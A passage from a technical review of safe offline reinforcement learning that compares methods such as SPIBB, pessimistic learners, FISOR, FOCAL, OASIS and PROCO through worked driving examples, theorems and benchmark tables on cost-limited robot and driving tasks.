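V is the largest possible size of a return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the model's predicted gain over the baseline. An earlier theorem held only if every state-action pair in the environment reached the required count. Here the policy falls back on the baseline for uncertain pairs, so the designer can choose the count threshold.

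But the margin is very loose. The main test was a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner, and γ = 0.95. The baseline earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 128 before subtracting the predicted gain, which can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require about 33 million records of each state-action pair outside the uncertain set. At practical thresholds, the case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments.

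Those experiments are fairly strong. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs per setting and measured the average performance of all the resulting policies and of the worst 1%. In the grid, a move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. Plain learning from the log beat the baseline on average but quite often produced a catastrophic policy, even from large logs, because it relied on its estimates for actions that appeared in the log only once or twice. SPIBB's worst runs mostly stayed above the baseline, with exceptions at low thresholds and with logs of only ten trips. A competing method that plans for the worst plausible environment stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and never went to the goal.

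Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. Weak baselines were easy to improve on safely, and SPIBB was needlessly cautious when the logs were small. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, only SPIBB passed the worst-1% test, although they counted some loss relative to the baseline as acceptable. On a simulated helicopter, a neural-network version improved the average return at thresholds of 1 and above, and the average of the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 and above. The same network without the rule did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score.

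A looser variant may also reduce the probability of an uncertain action, but not raise it. It has no guarantee, yet it did better in most of these experiments on both safety and average return. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) also classes it as a heuristic that outperformed the version with the proof. Sometimes, though, cutting an uncertain action makes the policy less cautious. At the bend, with a threshold of 300, both dropping back and pulling out are uncertain. The variant keeps pulling out at its full 1% because its estimated value is high, and cuts dropping back from 20% to zero.

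SPIBB also requires the baseline's probabilities, which many logs don't record. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the proof to a baseline estimated from the log, for environments with finitely many states. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens the rule and reports gains in both safety and average return at a threshold of 10.

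### A floor only as safe as the baseline

None of these guarantees is about harm. Laroche and colleagues call safety "an overloaded term" and use it to mean protection against errors in the learned model. They list exploration in hazardous environments as a separate subject. Their guarantee is a lower bound on return, set by the baseline policy's return.

With a threshold of 20, the new policy tailgates on 99% of visits to the bend instead of 79%. It also gets more reward, because the reward counts only metres covered, so it easily meets the guarantee. If the driver's normalized cost was 2.3, the theorem allows the new policy's cost to be 2.3 or higher. A designer could include harm in the reward, for example by subtracting 10 for each collision. The guaranteed minimum would then apply to the combined reward, and a policy could still trade a few more collisions for more distance.

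This assurance is still useful when people already trust the baseline. A hospital that is satisfied with its current dosing practice, and whose reward function captures what it cares about, gets some protection against an update that makes things worse.

### The lava gridworld

Li and colleagues make the bolder claim that pessimistic offline learners have a "survival instinct", meaning they tend to choose policies that can stay inside the log's support for the long run, even when the logged rewards are wrong. They first show this in a small gridworld, where an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. The key is worth +1, lava −1, and every other action −0.01. The agent can stay at the key until the 20-step episode ends.

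Li and colleagues used a log of 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best path to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava, always by the same path. They stopped recording whenever the agent touched lava or ran out of time. They trained on four versions of the log: one with the true rewards, one with all rewards set to zero, one with random rewards between 0 and 1, and one with the true rewards negated.

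A clone that picks the most frequent action in each state follows the 400 episodes into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty where records are scarce, scored 0.92, the best possible result, with all four reward versions. The zero-reward case shows why. Suppose the two paths separate at the first step, the agent on the lava path touches lava after four steps, and the penalty is 1/√N per step. The learner also gives any state with no recorded continuation the lowest value it allows, which is −17 at the fifth step.

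| Path | Episodes in the log | Penalty per step | Value if recording stops at the lava | Value if recording continues to step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the key | 100 | −0.10 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Through the lava | 400 | −0.05 | −17.2 | −1.0 |

The lava path has more records, so each step on it carries a smaller penalty. The learner rejects that path only because the recording stops there and the learner assigns a very low value to whatever comes next. The usual value updates carry that low value back to the fork. If Li and colleagues had kept recording while the agent walked on through the lava, which their environment permits, the learner would have chosen the lava path. The learner has no information about lava itself, so the safety information came from the person who stopped the recording.

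Staying close to the behavior policy would not have been enough here. With all rewards at zero, and assuming that states without records keep a starting estimate of zero, every action has the same estimated value. The best policy under a KL penalty is then an exact copy of the behavior policy, which walks into the lava 80% of the time. The policy that reaches the key chooses the 20% action at the fork every time, which puts it much further from the behavior policy, at a KL divergence of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Safety in this example comes from pessimism about the future and from choosing only actions that appear in the log, even if they are rare.

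### The constraint that pessimism hides

To generalise from the gridworld, Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as though it were solving a constrained Markov decision process. The cost is 1 for every step on which the policy is outside the log's support and 0 otherwise, and the limit is zero:

maximize expected return under the log's rewards, subject to expected cost = 0

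Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning has the same form as a safety problem that penalizes a car for every second it spends too close to the vehicle ahead, but its penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. The two problems match only if everything harmful lies outside the logged data.

The proof relies on a property called admissibility, which concerns all reward functions that agree with the log on recorded state-action pairs but can be as low as −R elsewhere. A learner is R-admissible if, under each of these functions, its policy does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers properly. One of these functions heavily penalizes each step outside the support. To do well under that function, a policy must leave the support very rarely, whatever the recorded rewards are.

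Li and colleagues prove admissibility for eight methods, including MOReL and two from their experiments, ATAC and PSPI. ATAC and PSPI train the critic to give the current policy about the lowest value consistent with the logged data. The proof doesn't cover CQL, implicit Q-learning, TD3+BC or BRAC, so it leaves out most of the methods that keep a policy close to the behavior policy.

Their main theorem has two conclusions. One is that the learned policy's true return comes close to the best possible, even though it learned from wrong rewards. The other is that the policy seldom leaves the support. The formal version assumes that:

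- the log covers every state-action pair that the best policy visits, in more than vanishing proportion;
- the log's rewards lie between −1 and 1;
- the log has a positive data bias, which the next part defines;
- at least one policy can stay inside the support forever;
- allowing a policy to leave the support slightly more often gains it only slightly more reward, and the log also covers the best policy that stays inside.

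Only the conclusion about return needs the positive bias. The bound on leaving the support is

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ ι

where the sum runs over all steps t, and ι shrinks as the log grows and the learner becomes more pessimistic. Discounting weakens this promise for long tasks. If a policy always leaves the support at step T, the left side equals γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and ι = 0.01, a policy could stay inside for 458 steps and leave on the next one in every single trip without breaking the bound. The robots in the experiments walk for up to 1,000 steps.

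The required pessimism can also be extreme. The learner must be (K/δ + 2)-admissible, where δ is a tolerance inside ι and K is the most a policy could gain by using it. With γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 200. At that value, a tolerance of 0.01 requires an R of about 20,000, although the real rewards never exceed 1. Li and colleagues describe milder conditions under which the gain shrinks in proportion to the tolerance, which would greatly reduce R.

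The safety claim follows as a corollary. If the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. The log can come from unsafe behavior, as long as someone deletes the unsafe states afterward. The corollary holds for any reward labels, so a mistaken reward can't lead the learned policy outside the log.

### Positive data bias and length bias

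A policy can avoid unfamiliar states and still do the task badly. To ensure that it does the task well, Li and colleagues require the log to have a positive data bias, meaning that every policy that stays in the log's support and does well on its possibly wrong rewards also does well on the true reward. The bias is 1/ε, where ε is the most that any of these policies falls short of the best policy's true return. If the bias is infinite, all of these policies are as good as the best one.

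A log from an optimal policy has infinite bias, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the logged data. An expert's log may not have infinite bias if the expert sometimes acts at random and makes serious mistakes with small probability. Those mistakes are then in the data's support, and a learner with a wrong reward may choose them every time.

The lava gridworld data has length bias, a form of positive bias in which longer recordings come closer to the best result. Li and colleagues give two ways of collecting data that produce it. One is to stop recording as soon as the reward drops well below the maximum. The other is to have a supervisor prevent any action from which even the best policy couldn't recover, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. A poor driver supervised by a good instructor could therefore produce a log with positive bias.

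The bias toward survival also gives users who trust the log more than the reward a reason to prefer a log with little variety. A broader log can let a learner achieve more when the reward is right, but it also contains more ways to survive, including bad ones, so a wrong reward does more harm.

### Training on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested the claim by training about 16,000 policies on 15 logs from three simulated robots and on 15 robot-arm tasks. The three robots are a hopper, a two-legged walker and HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end if it falls. The data for each robot include "medium" logs from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" logs from many policies of varying quality, and "medium-expert" logs from a mixture of partly trained and expert behavior. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

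Li and colleagues also propose estimating the data bias by dividing the best return by the shortfall of the worst of the three wrong-reward policies. The last column below gives this estimate for ATAC, taking 100 as the best score.

| Log | Average in the log | ATAC, true reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 11.8 |
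| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 1.7 |

On the hopper's medium log, ATAC scored about twice the log's average with every wrong reward, which was better than it did with the true reward. The true reward favors staying upright and moving forward, so the negated one favors falling over. Recordings in this log end when the hopper falls, and longer recordings almost always have higher scores. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so length doesn't distinguish them, and ATAC with wrong rewards scored below the log's average.

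Some of this success therefore comes from the benchmark. Li and colleagues recommend training every new method on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to find out how much of its score comes from maximizing reward. They also report that Shin, Dragan and Brown had already seen offline methods learn well from zero or random rewards on the same robots, but had not fully explained why.

The robot-arm tasks have a similar bias, partly because Li and colleagues modified the simulator. Every episode originally lasted 500 steps, but they made episodes end on success and treated the goal as a place where the arm can stay. With that change, ATAC inserted a peg 82% to 92% of the time under all four rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. Cloning did better at picking objects from a bin, succeeding 72% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 41% of the time with the true reward and 49% with zero reward.

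How long a robot stays up is the more direct measure for the safety claim. The table below gives average episode lengths, out of 1,000 steps, for policies trained with all rewards set to zero.

| Log | In the log | ATAC | PSPI | Implicit Q-learning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 1,000 | 898 | 539 | 595 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 197 | 905 | 1,000 | 223 | 25 |
| Hopper, expert | 973 | 997 | 999 | 608 | 19 |
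| Walker, medium | 840 | 1,000 | 998 | 831 | 105 |

ATAC stayed up longer than the recorded behavior on all ten hopper and walker logs, which is good evidence that the survival instinct exists. But a method in the same family can lack it, even when it learns from an almost perfect log. CQL fell sooner than the recorded behavior on six of the ten logs. On the hopper's expert log, it stayed up for about 19 steps, while the policy that made the log lasted about 973.

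### Why the falls had to go

Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which a robot falls. A fall ends the episode, and the learner treats the end of an episode as a state it can stay in without further penalty. If the falls remain in the data, falling counts as staying within the data's support.

Suppose the negated reward is −1 for each step the hopper stays up. With γ = 0.99, staying up forever is worth −100 and falling over is worth about 0, so the best policy under this reward is to fall at once. If the falls are deleted, the log contains nothing after the last upright state. Value estimates in ATAC and PSPI can go down to −200 here, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rate falling below staying up.

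To isolate the effect of the deletion, Li and colleagues trained on the true reward with the falls removed. On the hopper's expert log, ATAC still lasted 1,000 steps, but CQL dropped from 907 steps to 18 and implicit Q-learning from 993 to 238. CQL's collapse on this log therefore can't be attributed to the zero reward, since it also happened with the true reward. Li and colleagues suspect that training became less stable without terminal steps. A terminal step's target is only its recorded reward, so it anchors the other value estimates, which are computed from one another. On the walker's expert log, which has hardly any falls, CQL still walked for 998 steps.

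This is a problem for the view that behavior regularization provides safety by itself. According to the corollary, the user should delete the unsafe part of the log, but for two widely used methods, deleting it did more damage than leaving it in. The user also needs to know which transitions are unsafe, so a person has to apply a cost signal to the data before training, even though the learner never receives one.

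The experiments also had help that a user with only a log would not have. For each log and each version of the reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of pessimism, ran the resulting policies in the simulator, and kept the setting with the best true score. The best setting for ATAC on the hopper's medium log was 100 with zero reward and 1 with the negated reward. Tuning used only two training runs per setting, so luck could affect the choice. PSPI with random rewards on the hopper's medium-expert log averaged 925 steps during tuning but 546 in the ten final runs.

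### Logs with the costly steps removed

The closest test of the corollary uses the Safety-Gymnasium logs from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Li and colleagues took 16 logs for two robots, a point and a car, deleted every transition with a cost above zero, and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared the results with the benchmark's best method for each task, excluding plain cloning. The benchmark methods learn from the full log, including costs, and many are given the cost limit. The table gives normalized costs. Li and colleagues set the limit at 34.29, the harmonic mean of the benchmark's limits of 20, 40 and 80.

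| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best method with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| PointGoal2 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 1.31 |
| PointCircle1 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| CarButton1 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| CarCircle2 | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| Tasks over the limit | 7 | 10 | 9 |

ATAC exceeded the cost limit on slightly fewer tasks than methods built to stay under it, which is impressive for an algorithm trained without cost information. However, its breaches were much larger, mostly because of the four circle tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the logs for these tasks are hard to learn from, since other methods struggled with them too, but one of those methods kept its cost on PointCircle1 to 0.69.

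The corollary also sets a stricter standard than the benchmark. It predicts a policy that visits only safe states, which would have a cost near zero, and the training logs contained no costly transitions. The lowest figure either method reached on any task was 0.51, or about 17 units of cost per episode. The 0.94 on PointGoal1 counts as safe under the benchmark but is about 32 units. On PointCircle1, ATAC's cost was about 96 units.

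The theorem allows for some of this, because its bound reaches zero only with unlimited data and enough pessimism. Li and colleagues also say their analysis ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays in the support. Deleting individual steps probably makes that search harder. The log keeps the harmless steps that led up to each hazard, and the missing continuation is the learner's only sign to avoid them. With continuous states, a network can easily fill such a gap with a plausible value from nearby records. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and think better filtering might improve them.

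Li and colleagues acknowledge further limits to their work. They tested few algorithms, none model-based, and no tasks with camera images. Their estimate of the data bias requires training policies on wrong rewards and measuring the true return, so the owner of a log can't use it to check beforehand whether the log is safe to rely on.

They also warn that a log's bias can conflict with what its user wants, as when the data contain social prejudice. Offline learning then goes wrong even with the right reward, and changing the reward does little to correct it. The same would be true of a log of a driver who never dropped back from the tractor. Even if someone added a heavy penalty for tailgating to every record, a learner with a strong survival instinct would still tailgate, because the log contains no other way to drive.

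## The view that unsafe logs need explicit costs

Two driving logs can agree on every state, action and reward even if following a tractor closely is harmless on one road and will sooner or later kill someone on the other. Behavior cloning, TD3+BC and conservative Q-learning return the same policy for both logs, because their training data doesn't distinguish common dangerous actions from common good ones. When a log contains violations, researchers in offline safe reinforcement learning therefore add a cost label to each harmful step and limit the total cost that the policy may incur.

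### A price on cost beside a price on distance

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, give the objective that many of these methods share. The learner looks for a policy π and a multiplier λ that solve

max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: −E[R(τ)] + λ · (E[C(τ)] − κ) + w · L(π, β)

The λ term penalizes each unit of expected cost above the limit κ, and the learner raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit. The last term is behavior regularization with a fixed weight w. When the log comes from a habitual tailgater, this term pulls the policy toward the actions that the λ term penalizes.

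Suppose that tailgating at the bend has a cost of 1 per visit and the other two actions have a cost of 0, since the road was clear on all ten recorded overtakes. With a KL penalty of weight 3, the best policy multiplies the driver's probability for each action by exp((Q − λ · cost)/3) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Limit on cost per visit | λ | Dropping back | Tailgating | Pulling out |
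|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.8% | 81.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 59.3% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| 0.10 | 11.0 | 71.2% | 10.0% | 18.8% |

The car now drops back far more often than the driver did, which no closeness penalty could achieve. But it also pulls out into a blind bend on almost one visit in five, because the ten overtakes that happened to meet no truck have no cost. If every overtake at the bend is labeled with a cost of 1, whether or not a truck was coming, a limit of 0.25 leads to 75% dropping back, 23.9% tailgating and 1.1% pulling out. The labels therefore have to mark dangerous actions even when no harm resulted.

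BCQ-Lagrangian is the simplest method of this kind. It proposes actions as BCQ does, but adds a cost critic and the multiplier λ to the step that chooses among them.

Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ) applies the idea of conservative Q-learning to cost. It raises the estimated cost of actions outside the log until they count as unsafe, then excludes any action whose estimated cost is too high from its reward estimates. Because CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous by design, it could keep the car from pulling out at the bend, but it could also rule out a careful maneuver that the driver seldom tried.

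COptiDICE works with the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. It estimates how often the best policy within the cost limit would visit each recorded pair relative to the log, and weights the record by that ratio. To bring tailgating down to 25% of visits, it could weight each tailgating record by 0.32 and each record of dropping back by 3.7. It then estimates reward and cost as weighted averages over the recorded steps.

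### States from which safety is still possible

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over whole trips, so it does not identify when an accident became unavoidable. A car closing on the tractor at 15 metres per second from 10 metres away has not hit anything yet, so a cost on collisions is still zero. But braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 16 metres, so the collision is certain. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, classes a state as feasible if at least one policy starting there can satisfy the constraint at every later step. The car's state is infeasible because no policy can.

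FISOR, which Zheng, Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates feasibility from a log. It gives each harmless state a hazard score h of −1 and each costly state a score of 25, and then trains a hazard critic toward

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V_h(s′))

V_h(s′) is the lowest hazard among the actions available in the next state, and a state counts as infeasible if its V_h is above zero. The method approximates this minimum with a low expectile over logged actions, so it doesn't have to evaluate actions that are not in the logs. Implicit Q-learning similarly uses a high expectile to approximate a maximum.

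If a violation is certain k steps ahead whatever the car does, the recursion gives a hazard of exactly −1 + 26 · γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the hazard is above zero up to 324 steps before the violation, so a certain accident further off counts as avoidable. With a score of 1 instead of 25, the horizon would shrink to 68 steps.

The policy then maximizes return in states where safety is still possible and minimizes future violations in states where it isn't. In both cases, a limit on the KL divergence keeps the policy close to the logged behavior.

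*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* keeps this division in its method, FOCAL, but changes how the policy learns. FISOR clones the logged actions with exponential weights, as implicit Q-learning does, so the weights magnify errors in the critic's estimate exponentially. If the error in the exponent has a standard deviation of 1, the weight's standard deviation is 1.3 times its mean. At 2 it is 7 times the mean, and at 3 it is 90 times. FISOR's code clips the largest weights, but then the best actions all get the same weight.

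FOCAL uses the TD3+BC formula instead and switches the critic with the state. With a as the logged action and â as the policy's version of it, the policy minimizes

- (a − â)² − λ_r · Q_r(s, â) in feasible states, where Q_r estimates return;
- (a − â)² + λ_h · Q_h(s, â) in infeasible states, where Q_h estimates hazard.

During training, FOCAL uses its hazard critic to skip any record in which the driver took an unsafe action in a state that was still feasible, so the cloning term keeps the policy close only to the remaining records. When the car is driving, a generative network produces 16 candidate actions. FOCAL discards those with a hazard above zero and takes the one with the highest estimated return among the rest. If none is left, it takes the least hazardous of the 16.

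### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Researchers compare these methods on Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, whose logs record reward and cost for every step. Three simulators supply the tasks:

- In Safety-Gymnasium, a car-like robot has to complete an errand without entering hazard zones, or a walking robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost above a speed threshold.
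- In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, car, drone or ant runs forward or follows a circle, and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region.
- In MetaDrive, a car has to reach its destination without collisions or leaving the road, on three levels of road difficulty and three densities of traffic.

The FOCAL experiments cover 26 tasks, with a cost limit of 10 per episode in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run. The table also includes CDT, a sequence model that predicts actions from a target reward and a target cost, and LSPC, which uses a generative network like FOCAL's but trains it with exponential weights.

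| Method | CarButton1: reward | CarButton1: normalized cost | Average cost, Safety-Gymnasium | Average cost, Bullet-Safety-Gym | Average cost, MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.01 | 6.19 | 7.67 | 10.58 | 3.21 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.13 | 6.68 | 12.58 | 10.63 | 7.48 | 1 |
| CPQ | 0.22 | 40.06 | 11.51 | 5.28 | 0.24 | 12 |
| COptiDICE | −0.16 | 4.63 | 6.96 | 7.64 | 10.26 | 2 |
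| CDT | 0.17 | 7.05 | 3.65 | 2.09 | 1.45 | 10 |
| LSPC | −0.04 | 3.36 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 15 |
| FISOR | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 26 |
| FOCAL | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 26 |

Cloning exceeded the cost limit on every task, as the argument for explicit costs predicts. But adding a cost term alone did not fix this. BCQ-Lagrangian has cost labels, a cost limit and a closeness constraint, yet its average cost was higher than plain cloning's in all three families. Part of this may be due to tuning, since the settings for the older methods come from Liu and colleagues' library, and their benchmark uses much looser limits.

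Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe made CPQ too cautious on some tasks and unsafe on another. It stayed within the cost limit on 12 tasks, but its reward on those tasks never exceeded 0.00, the level of the worst trip in the log. On CarButton1, it incurred about 400 units of cost per episode against a limit of 10.

Only the two methods that separate feasible from infeasible states stayed within the limit everywhere. The amount of reward they gave up varied. In Safety-Gymnasium, FOCAL earned nearly as much reward as cloning (0.47 against 0.49) and incurred a twentieth of the safety cost. On CarButton1, both FISOR and FOCAL did slightly worse than the worst recorded trip. Cloning earned almost nothing there either, so the log may contain little good behavior.

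On CarGoal2, FOCAL's normalized cost averaged 0.65 across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since cost can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, almost twice the limit, even though the average was below it.

The hazard critic also rates some dangerous actions as feasible. On three tasks where violations occurred, it did so on 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps followed by a violation. Across five tasks, it rated the action as infeasible on 9% to 32% of safe steps. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* therefore claims no guarantee for individual states.

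A smaller experiment in the same work varied how closely FOCAL's proposed actions kept to typical logged ones. FOCAL's generative network proposes more typical actions when its random input is smaller, so the experiment fixed the scale of that input at 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1. On DroneRun, normalized cost rose from 0.80 to 1.26 and then 1.33 as the proposals became more typical. On CarGoal1, it was above 1.3 at all three scales. FOCAL's usual rule, which narrows the proposals only as the estimated hazard rises, gave costs of 0.58 on DroneRun and 0.80 on CarGoal1. The evidence is thin (four tasks, two of which had zero cost at every scale), but staying closer to the typical logged action did not make the robot safer on DroneRun or CarGoal1.

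### Logs that pull a policy the wrong way

Yao and colleagues trace the failures of regularized methods to the mix of behavior in the log. They compare the behavior policy with the best policy that meets the cost limit. They call a behavior policy tempting if it earns more reward than this best safe policy, which it can do only by breaking the limit, and conservative if it has both less reward and less cost. The tailgater's log is tempting, so staying close to it leads to violations. A log from a driver who never passes a slow tractor is conservative, and staying close to it produces an overly cautious policy.

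They support this with a bound on the gap in expected cost between the learned policy π and the best safe policy π*:

gap ≤ (2 · C_max / (1 − γ)) · [TV(log's states, π*'s states) + average TV(π, π*)]

C_max is the largest cost of a single step, and TV is the total variation distance between two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. A log far from the best policy makes the first distance large, and regularization toward that log keeps the second one large. But the bound gives little information about the size of the harm. With a largest cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 200, while the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100. Once the two distances add up to 0.5, the bound rules out nothing. It shows that a mismatch allows harm, but the evidence that it causes harm comes from experiments.

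If regularization pulls toward the log, one remedy is to change the log. The simplest way is to give safe and rewarding records more weight in training. Yao and colleagues found that this works when the log covers all kinds of behavior, but not when it is tempting, because the necessary records are missing. Their method, OASIS, generates them:

1. Train a diffusion model on short segments of logged states, each tagged with its total reward and total cost.
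2. Start from a logged state and generate a new segment for a chosen reward and a cost that fits the limit.
3. Use a second network to infer which action leads from each state to the next, and further networks to label each step with reward and cost.
4. Train BCQ-Lagrangian on the generated data.

The learner in the last step is also one of the baselines, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data. Both versions started from the same tempting logs, with a cost limit of 20 per episode.

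| Task | BCQ-Lagrangian on the log: reward | BCQ-Lagrangian on the log: normalized cost | On the reshaped data: reward | On the reshaped data: normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

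With the new data, the learner behaved safely on all six tasks under the same closeness constraint. When the data came from a simpler generator whose output largely did not reflect the requested reward and cost, the learner exceeded the limit on five of them, so new data alone was not enough. FISOR exceeded the limit on DroneRun, with a cost of 2.52, which suggests that its safety on the full logs depends on having enough safe trajectories to learn from.

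OASIS still needs labels. Its diffusion model needs costs to distinguish safe segments from unsafe ones, and the networks that label the generated steps can be wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations remain hard to reach from imperfect data. The reward on DroneRun also fell by more than four fifths.

### A log with no accidents

All of these methods learn what is dangerous from logged examples of danger. A careful operator's log has few or no such examples, so training on a safer log can produce a less safe policy. FOCAL, retrained on the lowest-cost fifth of trips, stayed within the limit on three speed-limit tasks, though its reward on the hopper fell from 0.83 to 0.27. Those trips still contained violations, at 10 to 19 units of cost each, because less than 3% of the logged trips had zero cost.

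Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed every unsafe record from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their motivating example is a robot whose operator stops it just before a collision. The recording ends in a state with no cost, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. When no step in the logs has a cost, FISOR's recursion gives every state a hazard of −1, so every state counts as feasible and the policy is optimized for reward everywhere.

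Their remedy, PROCO, creates the missing violations from a written description of the constraint.

1. A language model receives the meaning of the state variables, the constraint in ordinary language, and an instruction to be stricter than the constraint. It writes a cost function as code.
2. The code must flag all of up to 100 unsafe records that Xue and colleagues kept back, and the share of safe records that it flags must fall within a set range. Otherwise the language model gets feedback and tries again.
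3. An ensemble of networks learns from the log to predict the next state.
4. Starting from logged states, the current policy acts in this learned model for a few steps, with added noise. PROCO keeps the runs that reach a state flagged as unsafe.
5. The hazard critic trains on the log and these invented violations, using the worst next state that any network in the ensemble predicts. The policy trains on the original log only.

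The strictness in the first step compensates for errors in the third. Prediction errors accumulate with each simulated step, and Xue and colleagues prove that the margin for recognizing an infeasible state shrinks as the number of steps to the violation grows. Widening the unsafe zone reduces that number, which leaves a larger margin. For the car, a wider zone would mean flagging any gap under 5 metres as a collision.

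They added PROCO to FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, another offline safe method. A normalized cost of 1 here equals 10 units per episode.

| Method, trained on logs without violations | Reward | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
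| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |

In Xue and colleagues' tests, a policy trained only by cloning a log with no costly steps still averaged about 44 units of cost per episode. This counts against the view that staying close to a safe log is enough. It does not refute Li and colleagues, whose guarantee covers sufficiently pessimistic learners, because Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI. They did test CCAC, which estimates cost conservatively, and it met the limit on only 3 tasks.

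PROCO also cut FISOR's reward by more than two thirds. Some of these policies do little except avoid unsafe behavior. When Xue and colleagues put unsafe records back into the log, PROCO's cost rose moderately. They suspect that the cloning term then pulls the policy toward unsafe actions.

The method needs a constraint that someone can state in words and a program can check from the recorded state variables. This works for distance to an obstacle but would be harder for rude or confusing maneuvers. The learned model also has to be roughly accurate just outside the logged data. The method uses only 100 unsafe records, but someone still had to observe those violations. Safety dropped when Xue and colleagues left out the checking step. OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, but DeepSeek R1 gave less safe policies.

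### Inferring the constraint from what experts give up

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints that nobody has written down, without using any unsafe records. It assumes that skilled people pass up rewards when something forbids them. If a driver paid by the metre still slows down behind a tractor, and a simulated driver who doesn't slow down covers more ground, then the faster option probably breaks a rule.

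CF-KKT takes a short stretch of an expert's trip, adds random noise to the actions, and simulates the result with a dynamics model learned from the same set of trips. It then compares the rewards of the altered and original versions, adding to each an estimate of the reward the driver could still get afterward. If the altered version's total is higher, CF-KKT treats it as a likely violation and trains a constraint network to give it a positive score.

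Zhang and colleagues prove that the inference is correct if the expert is exactly optimal among safe drivers and the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. Their proof is by contradiction. If the altered stretch broke no rule, then following it with the best safe continuation would produce a safe trip with more reward than the expert's, so the expert would not have been optimal.

A second part of the training applies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained problem, directly to the expert's trips. At each point, either the constraint is slack and plays no role, or it is tight and its pull exactly offsets the reward's. So if an expert could gain reward by moving slightly left but doesn't, there should be a boundary there. Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions one step at a time, because applying them to whole trips made training break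 down on two of their robots.

CF-KKT was tested on four mazes with hidden obstacles and scored by the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, as a share of the total area the two cover.

| Method | Data for learning the constraint | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CF-KKT | Safe expert trips | 0.707 |
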